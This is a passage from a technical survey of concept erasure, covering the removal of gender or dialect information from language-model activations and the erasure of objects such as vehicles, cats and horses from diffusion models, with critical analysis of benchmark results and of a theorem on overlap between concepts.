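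The erasure method Obliviator looks for a function of the activation and a function of the label that vary together. If no such pair exists in a rich enough family of functions, the activation and the label are independent. Obliviator trains a network to weaken this dependence while preserving information about the original activation, rearranges the result so that the useful information is easier to keep, and repeats. It reduced recovery of the label to near chance on every dataset, and accuracy often fell most in the later stages of erasure.

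The loss of accuracy also varied with the language model. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from the activations of a DeepSeek model with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession, provided that the method could use the profession labels. The heavy losses with BERT are therefore partly due to how BERT mixes gender with profession. Removing dialect reduced accuracy on sentiment more when the data were skewed, with 80% of the happy tweets in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones in the other.

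Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost further with an autoencoder. Its encoder $e$ produces the edited activation, and its decoder $d$ has to rebuild the original from that and the gender label $c$:

$$\lVert x-d(e(x),c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),c)$$

The second term is Obliviator's measure of dependence, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the edited activation doesn't need to contain gender, but it has to contain everything else.

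| Method (BERT, biographies) | Figures from | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 56% |
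| Obliviator with profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Each team trained its own classifiers, so small differences between their rows mean little. The autoencoder's lead over Obliviator is large, but it comes from a single comparison. The autoencoder's theoretical guarantee is less useful here because it assumes gender is independent of everything else in the activation, and in these biographies gender is associated with profession.

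### How much has to go

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets an upper bound on what an edited activation $y$ can keep. Write $I$ for the number of bits that one thing provides about another, and $H(x\mid z)$ for the bits needed to identify $x$ when the label $z$ is already known. Since $y$ comes from $x$ alone,

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z)+I(y;x\mid z)$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, and the second can't exceed $H(x\mid z)$. With four equally likely biographies, two of women and two of men, identifying one takes two bits. One of those bits is gender, so perfect erasure can keep at most the other. It keeps that bit by pairing each woman's biography with a man's and giving both the same edited activation. One-to-one pairing works whenever the probabilities in the two groups match, for instance if each group has one biography with probability 70% and another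 with 30%. When they don't match, the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* keeps less than $H(x\mid z)$.

This limit allows most of the information in a biography to be kept, because a two-valued label contains at most one bit and a biography contains many more. But it doesn't measure whether the information kept is useful. Pairing a female surgeon with a male cook keeps as many bits as pairing her with a male surgeon, but is useless for predicting professions. Some loss is also unavoidable with any method, because if most surgeons are men and most nurses are women, an activation that is independent of gender cannot correctly identify everyone's profession.

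### Surgeons and nurses

The same association creates a conflict over what the eraser should achieve. Suppose there are ten surgeons, eight of them men, and ten nurses, eight of them women. A linear score gives every surgeon 1 and every nurse 0, so men average 0.8 and women 0.2. Linear guardedness forbids that difference. One way to remove it is to subtract 0.3 from every man's score and add 0.3 to every woman's:

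| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Nurses | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are now equal, but anyone who knows that a person is a surgeon can infer the person's gender from the score. The edit also cut the distance between male surgeons and female nurses from 1 to 0.4, which makes the most common members of the two professions harder to tell apart.

He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If linear guardedness holds overall, then

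$$(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1=-q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Here $q$ is the share of surgeons, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the covariances between activation and gender among nurses and among surgeons, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the shares of women in each profession, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the professions' average activations. In the example both sides equal 0.096. If the professions differ in their share of women and still differ in average activation, the right side is not zero, so gender must remain linearly detectable within at least one profession. Perfect nonlinear erasure faces a similar conflict. The gender information that remains within professions may help explain why the recognition gap came back when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier, since that gap compares women and men within each profession.

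He and colleagues tested the consequences on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.77 at detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.87. Linear detection of collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73. A variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each diagnosis by removing up to two dimensions. With this variant, the attacker still scored 0.77, but detection of collapsed lungs recovered to 0.87. By design, the variant leaves the overall association between tubes and collapsed lungs in place.

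An instruction to erase gender is ambiguous even if every label is correct. It could mean that gender should be undetectable among all applicants, or among applicants for the same job.

### Labels in place of a definition

None of these methods uses a definition of gender. LEACE's formula requires only activations and labels, and it would work the same way if the labels were "weapon" and "not a weapon". Linear guardedness is therefore possible without a definition, as long as someone can label the examples, but the labels then determine what the method removes.

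Some labelling mistakes are harmless. If an annotator gives a random tenth of the biographies the wrong gender, the two measured averages move closer together along the same line. LEACE's formula depends on the direction of $\delta$ but not its length, so with enough data the edit stays the same. A systematic mistake, such as recording every female surgeon as a man, generally changes the direction of $\delta$, and the true averages of women and men can still differ after the edit. A classifier trained on the same wrong labels would not reveal the problem.

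The standard datasets contain systematic substitutions of this kind. In the tweets, the "race" label records whether the writing is in African-American English or Standard American English, and Simai and colleagues point out that nobody asked the writers about their race. A method that passes the test on these tweets has therefore removed information about dialect. Saillenfest and Lemberger also use a set of word vectors in which each word is labelled male-biased, female-biased or neutral according to its position along a gender direction in the vectors themselves. Classifiers recover those labels from the original vectors with 100% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the labels came from those vectors.

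Weapons would present a further difficulty because the average for "not a weapon" depends on which examples the engineer includes. The biography labels divide people into two groups, each with its own average, but "not a weapon" covers kitchens, weather and tax law. If she compares weapons only with tools, $\delta$ will mostly reflect what distinguishes a gun from a drill. If she compares them with sentences about the weather, $\delta$ will also reflect being a solid object, so the edit will change the representation of drills too.

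## Vehicles and cars: whether erasing a category removes its members

Researchers who erase gender have a label for every biography, but someone who wants to remove a concept from an image model often supplies only a word. If that word names a broad category, such as "vehicle", erasing the category should also erase its members. A car satisfies any reasonable definition of a vehicle, so on the classical account a model that can still draw cars can still draw vehicles.

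### Erasing "vehicle"

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasing a category removes its members in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation, covers 79 everyday objects in 11 broader classes. Prompts can specify an object's size, colour and material. Each attribute has three options and can also be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, generated four pictures per prompt, and checked them with image-recognition models.

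In one test, researchers erased the name of a class and then asked for pictures of its members. The table shows how often the pictures still contained something from the erased class, for seven of the 11 classes.

| Erased class | Before erasure | After erasure (range over six methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% |
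| Food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% |

Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on cars, buses and boats. Models edited to erase "food" no longer drew food for the prompt "food", but they still drew a large pizza when prompted for one. In seven of the 11 classes, members still appeared more than 80% of the time with every erasure method.

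The bigger drops for "kitchen" and "indoor" are hard to interpret, because a fork is not a kind of kitchen. The check tested whether the class appeared in the picture, so the score would also fall if the model drew the fork without a kitchen around it.

Erasing an object's own name worked much better. On average, the object appeared in 23% to 34% of pictures from its 64 prompts, down from 93%. Cars were among the hardest objects to remove, and still appeared in 35% to 81% of pictures under the four methods with separate figures. Objects also came back more often as prompts added more attributes. For example, a model could still draw a red bird after "bird" was erased.

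Erasing "cup" also removed many wine glasses, which should have survived. They appeared in fewer than half of the pictures that should have had one, down from 91%. Since the methods removed hardly any cars when erasing "vehicle", the results are roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the definitions.

### Cats, kittens and tigers

"Cat" is a more specific category than "vehicle", and its members are more alike. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) includes "cat" in EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. For each erased concept, the benchmark tests some close variants that should also be erased and some look-alikes that should be kept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised each animal in pictures that Stable Diffusion generated after "cat" was erased.

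| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British Shorthair | Lynx | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| ESD | 14% | 29% | 38% | 47% | 75% | 94% |
| UCE | 47% | 73% | 56% | 64% | 69% | 90% |
| MACE | 7% | 31% | 18% | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 19% | 37% | 74% | 99% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 12% | 27% |

Here, erasing the category does remove some of its members. Most methods removed many tabbies and British Shorthairs but left most tigers. Receler, which trains small extra layers against prompts designed to bring the concept back, removed nearly all the cats but also most of the tigers. AdvUnlearn, which also trains against such prompts, removed four fifths of the tabbies but hardly any kittens. No method affected pictures of houses or hot-air balloons.

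Amara and colleagues call kittens and tabbies "paraphrases" of "cat", but they are kinds of cat. Across ten animals, every erasure method left these variants in place more often than the animal it was told to erase. A low score for tabbies may also overstate how much was removed, since the classifier could reject a picture of a cat that isn't a tabby.

More strangely, after UCE erased "goat", Nubian goats still appeared in 70% of the pictures that should have had them, while sheep appeared in only 37% of theirs, down from 99%. A Nubian goat is a goat by any definition, and its prompt even contains the word "goat".

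### A model with a built-in hierarchy

Stable Diffusion has no explicit record that cars are vehicles. Erasing a category might remove its members more reliably in a model that represents such relations. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that match pictures with captions. One is a version of CLIP, the kind of model that provides Stable Diffusion's text encoder. CLIP turns each picture and caption into a point and learns to put matching ones close together.

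The other model, MERU, does this in hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. General concepts tend to lie near the centre and specific ones further out. Each caption also has a cone that opens outwards and should contain the pictures it describes, so category membership has a geometrical counterpart.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues removed "dog" from CLIP and MERU by pushing pictures of dogs away from their captions while continuing to train the models on other material. They then measured how often each model still matched a picture of a dog with the right label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this rate fell from 66.4% to 21.2% for CLIP and from 94.6% to 0.0% for MERU. On dog breeds, it fell from 73.2% to 31.5% for CLIP and from 70.8% to 10.8% for MERU. Removal was much less complete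 on a third set, where CLIP still recognised 83.1% of the dogs and MERU 38.0%.

MERU lost more of what it should have kept than CLIP did. Its accuracy on the cats in the breed test fell from 72.0% to 66.3%, while CLIP's stayed at about 75%. MERU also got worse at recognizing horses. It had been mistaking them for dogs before the removal, so the method apparently treated them as dogs and removed them too. Erasing a category in a hierarchy removes the right members only if the model has placed the right things in that category.

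The forget set already contained members of the category, so the experiment doesn't show that erasure spreads from a category's name to its members. The set had about 510,000 captioned pictures from 22 Reddit forums, including forums for corgis, beagles and chihuahuas. The hierarchy also wasn't enough by itself. When Pujol Vidal and colleagues used only the part of the method that adjusts the cones, MERU still recognised at least 73% of the dogs in CIFAR-10, about as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. Adjusting the cones did make a difference when the method also pushed pictures and captions apart. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between settings mean little.

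Even after the most complete removal, MERU's image encoder could still distinguish dogs. A linear probe trained on its activations identified 85.5% of the dogs in CIFAR-10, almost the same share as for CLIP. The method had mostly broken the link between pictures of dogs and the word "dog".

### The word or the category

There are two likely reasons why cars survive the erasure of "vehicle". The model may store vehicles as a loose collection of members with little in common, so removing any single feature would not erase them all. Or the methods may change only how the model responds to the word "vehicle".

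The way the methods work supports the second explanation. ESD, for example, fine-tunes a copy of the model so that its prediction for the prompt $c$ matches

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where the predictions come from the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is ordinary guidance with the sign reversed, so it pushes the picture away from the prompt. If $c$ is "vehicle", training never uses the word "car". Cars disappear only if the changes to the weights happen to affect them too. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) lists ESD, UCE and SPM among the methods that erase using text prompts alone.

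A model prompted with "vehicle" may also draw only some kinds of vehicle. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, asked several models to draw general categories and used a classifier to measure how likely each picture was to show a member of the category. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.33 out of 1, and it scored 26% of the maximum for covering a variety of members. Ambiguous words and classifier errors probably account for part of the shortfall, but an erasure method that relies on the model's own response to "vehicle" may still miss much of the category.

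The first explanation fits some of the evidence, since kinds of cat are more alike than kinds of vehicle and were affected more when their category was erased. But the five most typical vehicles in Rosch and Mervis's study, which include cars, trucks and buses, shared 36 attributes. If erasure worked on what members share, erasing "vehicle" should have removed at least those five. Animals share heads, eyes and usually legs, yet they survived the erasure of "animal" just as well.

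If the methods edit only the response to a word, prompts that avoid the erased word without naming a narrower kind should often still produce the concept. The explanation that the category is loosely organised gives no reason to expect this. *EMMA* (2025) reports that models edited with five different methods still generated erased concepts when prompts described them indirectly. The tests by Lu and colleagues also support the word-based explanation, since churches came back when an optimised invented word replaced "church".

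Another way to separate the explanations is to give the method some members to erase and see whether others disappear too. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) used a language model to list 15 variants of each target, such as "puppy" and "Chihuahua" for "dog", and 15 neighbours to keep, such as "cat". They trained on ten of the variants and held back five. Their method extends ESD by training the model to erase the variants along with the target while preserving the neighbours.

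| Objects still recognisable | No erasure | ESD, name only | CRCE, with variants and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Variants in the training list | 87% | 38% | 13% |
| Variants held back | 92% | 40% | 26% |
| Neighbours held back | 81% | 70% | 80% |

Erasing the listed variants also removed many unlisted ones. General damage to the model doesn't explain this, because neighbouring concepts were better preserved than under ESD. The members must therefore be connected inside the model in a way that lets erasing some remove others, which counts against the idea that they are too loosely linked to be erased together. However, a quarter of the unlisted variants survived, so what gets removed still depends on which variants are listed.

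Saha and colleagues also removed a list, but of descriptions of one object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", rather than different kinds of furniture. Removing the descriptions one after another suppressed couches better than removing only "couch" or removing all the descriptions at once. Models edited to remove all 63 at once still drew couches. Saha and colleagues give no figures for how one-by-one removal affected other objects, so some of its success may come from damaging the model repeatedly.

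On balance, the failure occurs mostly because the methods edit the network's response to a word. Cats may have inherited more of the erasure than vehicles because the two categories differ in how alike their members are. Some newer methods don't rely on inheritance and instead take the category's structure from outside the network. In *DyME* (2025), characters belong to a series and series to a brand, so erasing Disney means suppressing every listed character. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) uses a language model to find a common parent for related targets, then removes them together. These methods require someone to list the category's members, but not to define the category.

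### Typicality or similar words

If erasing "cat" removed the most typical cats first and left the least typical, the network might be organising cats around a prototype. The fading that Saha and colleagues found looks a little like this, but neither of their two measures of distance was typicality. One was the number of attributes added to or changed in the prompt. A large red metallic car is three attributes from "car" and a rubber car is only one, yet the metallic car is surely more typical.

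The other measure was the similarity between the two prompts in CLIP's text encoder. This often correlates with typicality. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026), for example, finds that CLIP places "a face" closer to "a human face" than to an animal or cartoon face. But the two measures can differ. Xue and colleagues found that "dog" is 0.42 from "cat" and 0.47 from "pig" in CLIP's space, but 0.53 from "service dog". Service dogs mostly look like ordinary dogs, so based on typicality, erasing "dog" should remove them before cats, but based on distance in CLIP's space, it should remove cats first.

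In the table above, ESD reduced the held-back variants far more than the neighbours. Distance alone would not predict this if other objects have distances like those for "dog". The result does not clearly support typicality, though, because CLIP's distances compare whole phrases, while the denoiser receives an activation for every token, including "dog" in "service dog".

Xue and colleagues also tried replacing their list of variants with random points near the target in CLIP's space. 62% of the held-back variants remained recognisable with the random points, compared with 26% with the list. Closeness to a word in that space is evidently a poor guide to whether something belongs to the word's category.

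*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of erasing each of 25 concepts, including five kinds of dog and five kinds of vehicle, on the others. The damage was mostly to nearby concepts, but erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. This is another pattern that distance cannot explain, because the distance between two words is the same in both directions. Typicality could produce the asymmetry, but so could differences in how well the model draws each concept. Bell cotes and oboes, which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time, got worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased.

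Similarity between prompts, including the words they share, is therefore the safer explanation for most of the fading, but it doesn't account for everything. Kittens are close to cats in meaning and appearance, yet they survived AdvUnlearn far better than tabbies did. None of these experiments compared survival with people's ratings of typicality. A direct test would be to erase "bird" and check whether robins disappear before chickens and penguins, using names equally close to "bird" in the text encoder.

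## Horses and donkeys: concepts that overlap

When Amara and colleagues tested ways of erasing "cat" from Stable Diffusion, the Receler method removed the most cats but also the most tigers. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that every thorough method faces this trade-off because similar concepts overlap inside the network. Their running example is "horse". Horses and donkeys are different species with different numbers of chromosomes. But if overlap makes "horse" hard to erase without affecting similar concepts, defining "horse" doesn't solve the problem.

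### From overlap to damage

Wang and colleagues assign each concept a region in the space of activations. They run a prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.4, stop halfway through the denoising, and average the output of one cross-attention layer over the whole picture to get a single point for the prompt. The horse region contains the points for all prompts whose pictures contain a horse, so "a jockey at the racetrack" can belong to it without mentioning a horse. They then expand the region to include everything within a radius $\rho$ of any of those points.

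The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the thickened horse region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(H\cap O)}{\mathrm{vol}(H)}$$

Here $H$ is the thickened horse region and $O$ combines the thickened regions of all other concepts. Nobody can measure these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. For horse, they counted the horse points that had a point from some similar concept within a distance $\rho$, which they set to the median distance between two horse points. The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

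Their theorem connects $\kappa$ with two measures of success. Erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt, however indirect, produces a horse with a probability above $\varepsilon$. The preservation error $\gamma$ is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average. The theorem says that

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The constant $L$ comes from assuming smoothness, meaning that moving an activation by a distance $d$ changes the probability of drawing a horse by at most $L\,d$.

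The proof starts with a prompt that always produces a horse. A robust edit must lower the probability of a horse from 1 to $\varepsilon$ or less, so by smoothness the activation has to move at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Wang and colleagues also assume that every activation in the horse region moves by some minimum distance, which they calculate from smoothness. They extend this minimum to the thickened region, arguing that nearby activations should move about equally far. Finally, they assume that at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts land in the overlap. If that fraction moves at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$ and the rest don't move, the average movement across prompts for other concepts is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

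To estimate $L$, they made small and large changes to prompts, such as moving the horse to a beach or replacing it with a castle, and measured how far the activation moved and how much the probability of a horse changed. Across all pairs of prompts, the probability changed by at most 0.174 per unit of distance. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, horse activations must therefore move at least 0.95/0.174 ≈ 5.5 units. Multiplying by $\kappa$ gives a minimum preservation error of 4.9 for dog, 4.4 for horse and 1.5 for castle. If the developer tolerates a horse half the time, the minimum for horse falls to 2.3. It reaches zero only if $\kappa$ is zero or the model may keep drawing horses freely.

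Real edits move activations by similar distances. Six methods that erased "horse" moved the horse activations by roughly 6 to 16 units. One of them, TRUST, fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target. It moved the activations for horses by 15.8 units, for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and for castles and cars by 3.1.

### Where the proof is weak

The last assumption equates two different fractions. $\kappa$ is the share of the horse region that other concepts cover, but the proof depends on the share of other concepts' prompts that fall inside the horse region. Of the 64 labels besides "horse" in the test vocabulary, only seven count as its neighbours, and Wang and colleagues report that overlap with the rest is negligible. So if each label has the same number of prompts, at most about 11% of the prompts can fall in the overlap, not 81%. Averaging over the neighbours alone,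 as the experiments do, makes the assumption more plausible, but the two fractions can still differ.

The extension to the thickened region is also doubtful. If a donkey prompt never produces a picture of a horse, the probability of a horse is already zero, so the edit doesn't need to lower it. Smoothness implies that such a prompt lies at least 1/0.174 ≈ 5.7 units from any prompt that always produces a horse. It can be in the overlap only if $\rho$ is at least that large, and even then smoothness doesn't require its activation to move. If a donkey prompt does often produce horses, its activation has to move, but then the edit is removing horses, as it should. The smoothness assumption alone therefore doesn't show that the edit must make good pictures of donkeys worse.

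The theorem doesn't cover every way of erasing a concept either. A filter that checks each finished picture and blocks any that contains a horse would leave the activations unchanged but let almost no horses through. This breaks the smoothness assumption, which has to hold between the original model and the edited one. Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ only within the original model.

The inequality is therefore better as a hypothesis about how existing methods behave than as a law about erasure. Their experiments test the hypothesis.

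### Thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on the concepts dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. Direct prompts named the target, while indirect prompts instead used words that often accompany it in captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for horse. A CLIP-based classifier then gave each picture one of 65 labels. The neighbour score is the share of pictures of neighbouring concepts that the classifier recognised, relative to the share for the original model. The table shows results for six of the methods, averaged over the five targets.

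| Method | Target absent after direct prompts | Target returned after indirect prompts | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

Before any edit, indirect prompts produced the target 58.7% of the time. SEOT, which adjusts the text encoder's output while the model is running, preserved most neighbours but let the target return in a quarter of the indirect tests. STEREO almost eliminated the target but also removed most of its neighbours. No method averaged both above 90% in the first column and above 80% in the last. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4%.

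Stronger erasure clearly tends to damage more neighbouring concepts, but not always. SLD, which steers the denoising away from the target, leaked less than STEREO and preserved over three times as many neighbours. Robust erasure therefore can't require most of the damage that STEREO causes.

The theorem also predicts more damage where the overlap is greater. STEREO's score for neighbours falls in the predicted order, from 31.96% for castle to 27.60% for cat, 14.71% for horse, 13.75% for bear and 1.81% for dog. However, this is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because of what the neighbours are.

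### Mares are horses

The neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A developer who wants to erase dogs wants to erase these too, just as erasing "vehicle" should remove cars. STEREO's preservation score of 1.81% is the worst in the study, but it is nearly perfect for erasing dogs.

The appendices list the neighbours for each target, and the damage score is a plain average over that list. They don't include a score for each neighbour, but the average limits how much of the loss can come from members of the target and how much from genuine neighbours. For "horse", the list is pony, mare, stallion, foal, donkey, zebra and mule. An average of 14.71% means a total loss equal to 5.97 of the seven. Donkeys, zebras and mules can account for at most 3 of that, so the four kinds of horse account for at least 2.97 and at most 4, or between about half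 and two thirds of the loss. The same arithmetic for the other targets gives the last column below, assuming that the edit didn't make the model better at drawing any neighbour.

| Erased concept | κ | Neighbours that are members of it | Neighbours kept by STEREO | Share of the loss that falls on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | none of 6 | 32.0% | 0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 (kitten) | 27.6% | 0–28% |
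| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7% | 50–67% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 (all but koala) | 13.8% | 77–93% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8% | 100% |

The proportion of members rises in the same order as $\kappa$, so it explains the falling scores just as well as the theorem does. The castle row is debatable, because a fortress, a citadel and a keep could all count as castles or parts of castles. If they do, between 26% and 73% of the loss was correct, and the proportion no longer rises in exactly the same order as $\kappa$.

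As with the tabbies, a lost label may only mean that the model drew another breed. The last column therefore gives the share of the loss that could, at most, be correct erasure.

$\kappa$ also depends on which neighbours are included. Among those that are themselves horses, mare alone gives "horse" a $\kappa$ of 0.78, pony gives 0.72 and stallion 0.66. Among the neighbours that should survive erasure, donkey gives 0.41, zebra 0.30 and mule 0.22. Their combined $\kappa$ must lie between 0.41 and the overall 0.81, so the minimum preservation error is between 2.2 and 4.4. For "dog", the entire $\kappa$ of 0.89 comes from neighbours that are themselves dogs. Fox, coyote, jackal, dingo and hyena were also candidates, but their average activations were too far from those of dogs to count as neighbours.

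Wang and colleagues later added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car to fill the gap between castle and the animals. All the neighbours of snake, fish and tree are members of those concepts, such as cobras, cod and oaks. Averaged over four methods, the share of neighbours kept fell from 65.0% for snake to 58.8% for car as $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. Membership can't explain much of this order, because nearly all the neighbours of the five concepts are members. But that also means nearly all of them should have been erased, so keeping a lower share mostly indicates better erasure.

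The same problem affects their examples of success. In the detailed results for ten targets, only three combinations of method and target pass both thresholds. ESD on "snake" suppressed 97.9% of the snakes in direct tests but kept 81.3% of the cobras, pythons and other kinds of snake. SEOT on "castle" barely changed the response to indirect prompts, which produced a castle 6.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% originally. AdvUnlearn's result on "castle" is more convincing, because direct prompts produced no castles, indirect prompts produced one 1% of the time, and 83.1% of the neighbours were kept.

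The damage is still real. Even if STEREO removed every pony, mare, stallion and foal, it must also have lost about two thirds of the donkeys, zebras and mules to reach such a low average. It also lost 73% of the unrelated control concepts after erasing "horse", so overlap is a poor explanation for much of the loss among donkeys, zebras and mules.

"Cat" is a better test. STEREO kept 90% of the controls but lost at least 65% of the lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs. If "cat" means only domestic cats, this is probably the study's best evidence that thorough erasure selectively harms genuine neighbours. AdvUnlearn did much less harm. It removed every cat in both kinds of test and kept between 66% and 91% of the wild cats, depending on how many kittens it removed. It may therefore pass both thresholds if kittens are left out of the score.

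A broader score for "dog", covering foxes, coyotes and other candidates as well as controls, fell from 78.9% to 4.8% under STEREO, which also suggests heavy damage. However, 150 of the 650 pictures behind that score are controls, and STEREO supposedly kept 64% of them, which alone should give a score of up to 15%. The two results are hard to reconcile, so neither can safely be used to say how many foxes survived.

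### Movement is not harm

The theorem puts a lower limit on how far activations move, but this doesn't imply a lower limit on visible damage, even with smoothness. Smoothness guarantees only that a large change in the picture requires a large movement in activations. An edit could still push donkey activations far in a direction that has no effect on pictures of donkeys.

Wang and colleagues measured movement separately, at a later layer and without averaging over the picture, so these distances are much larger than the earlier ones.

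| Target and method | Movement of neighbours | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, ESD | 235.4 | 93.5% |
| Dog, STEREO | 257.0 | 1.8% |
| Castle, ESD | 128.4 | 83.0% |
| Castle, STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0% |

For dog, the neighbours moved only 9% further when nearly nothing was kept than when nearly everything was. For castle, the method that moved the neighbours further did less harm. The direction of the movement, or what happens in later layers, evidently matters more than the distance.

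These distances also supply the most precise evidence for the theorem, but that evidence depends on combining measurements from different layers. If a method meets the bound exactly, dividing $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ by the measured movement should give the same $L$ for every target. For STEREO, Wang and colleagues get values of $L$ that agree to within 7.8%, using $\kappa$ from the middle of the network and the movement from the later layer. The theorem requires both from the same place. They also report $\kappa$ at the later layer, where it is 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.91 for bear and 0.76 for dog. With those values, the implied $L$ varies more than threefold.

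$\kappa$ varies with the denoising step and the model as well as the concept. For castle, it is 0.77 a fifth of the way through denoising and 0.27 at the halfway point. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, it is 0.72. Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of the five targets, which is fairly stable across layers and steps, but the values can't be used to predict precisely how much damage a given erasure must do.

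The underlying problem also appears in FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture. After ESD erased "castle" from FLUX, only 40.5% of the neighbouring buildings survived, compared with 98.9% of the controls. Wang and colleagues couldn't test the role of overlap in this model because their estimate of $\kappa$ was near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots.

### Choosing what replaces the horse

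Even if overlap makes some damage likely, a designer can try to limit it by controlling what the model draws in place of the target. Many methods train the model to treat the erased name like an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues, whose graph of side effects showed that damage is mostly local, compared replacements using the same 25 concepts. In one test, they replaced "English springer", a breed of spaniel, with a synonym, a closely related breed, the general term "dog", an unrelated concept or an empty prompt.

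Replacing a concept with a synonym caused the least damage but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as the empty prompt. The best replacement was a close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. This makes sense if concepts occupy regions, because moving to a neighboring region should do less damage than moving to a distant one.

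Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), looks for the replacement automatically. If $c$ is the concept to erase, $r$ the replacement, $\epsilon_\theta$ the original denoiser and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ the edited one, it solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\max_{r}\;\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(r)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the edited model responds to the target $c$ as the original model responded to the replacement $r$, while keeping its response to $r$ unchanged. The loss has one term for the error in each of these goals. Training minimises both terms, while the search for $r$ tries to make them large. A large first term rules out synonyms of $c$, and a large second term picks out the concept that the edit disturbs most, which is usually a close relative of $c$. The first term alone would favour a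 concept as unlike $c$ as possible, so the choice of $r$ depends on $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the terms. The replacement can also be a mixture of several concepts.

Replacing a concept with its nearest relative suits dog breeds better than weapons. The nearest relative of a pistol is probably another gun, so someone would have to decide which relatives are harmless and restrict the search to those.

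### Taking the overlap apart

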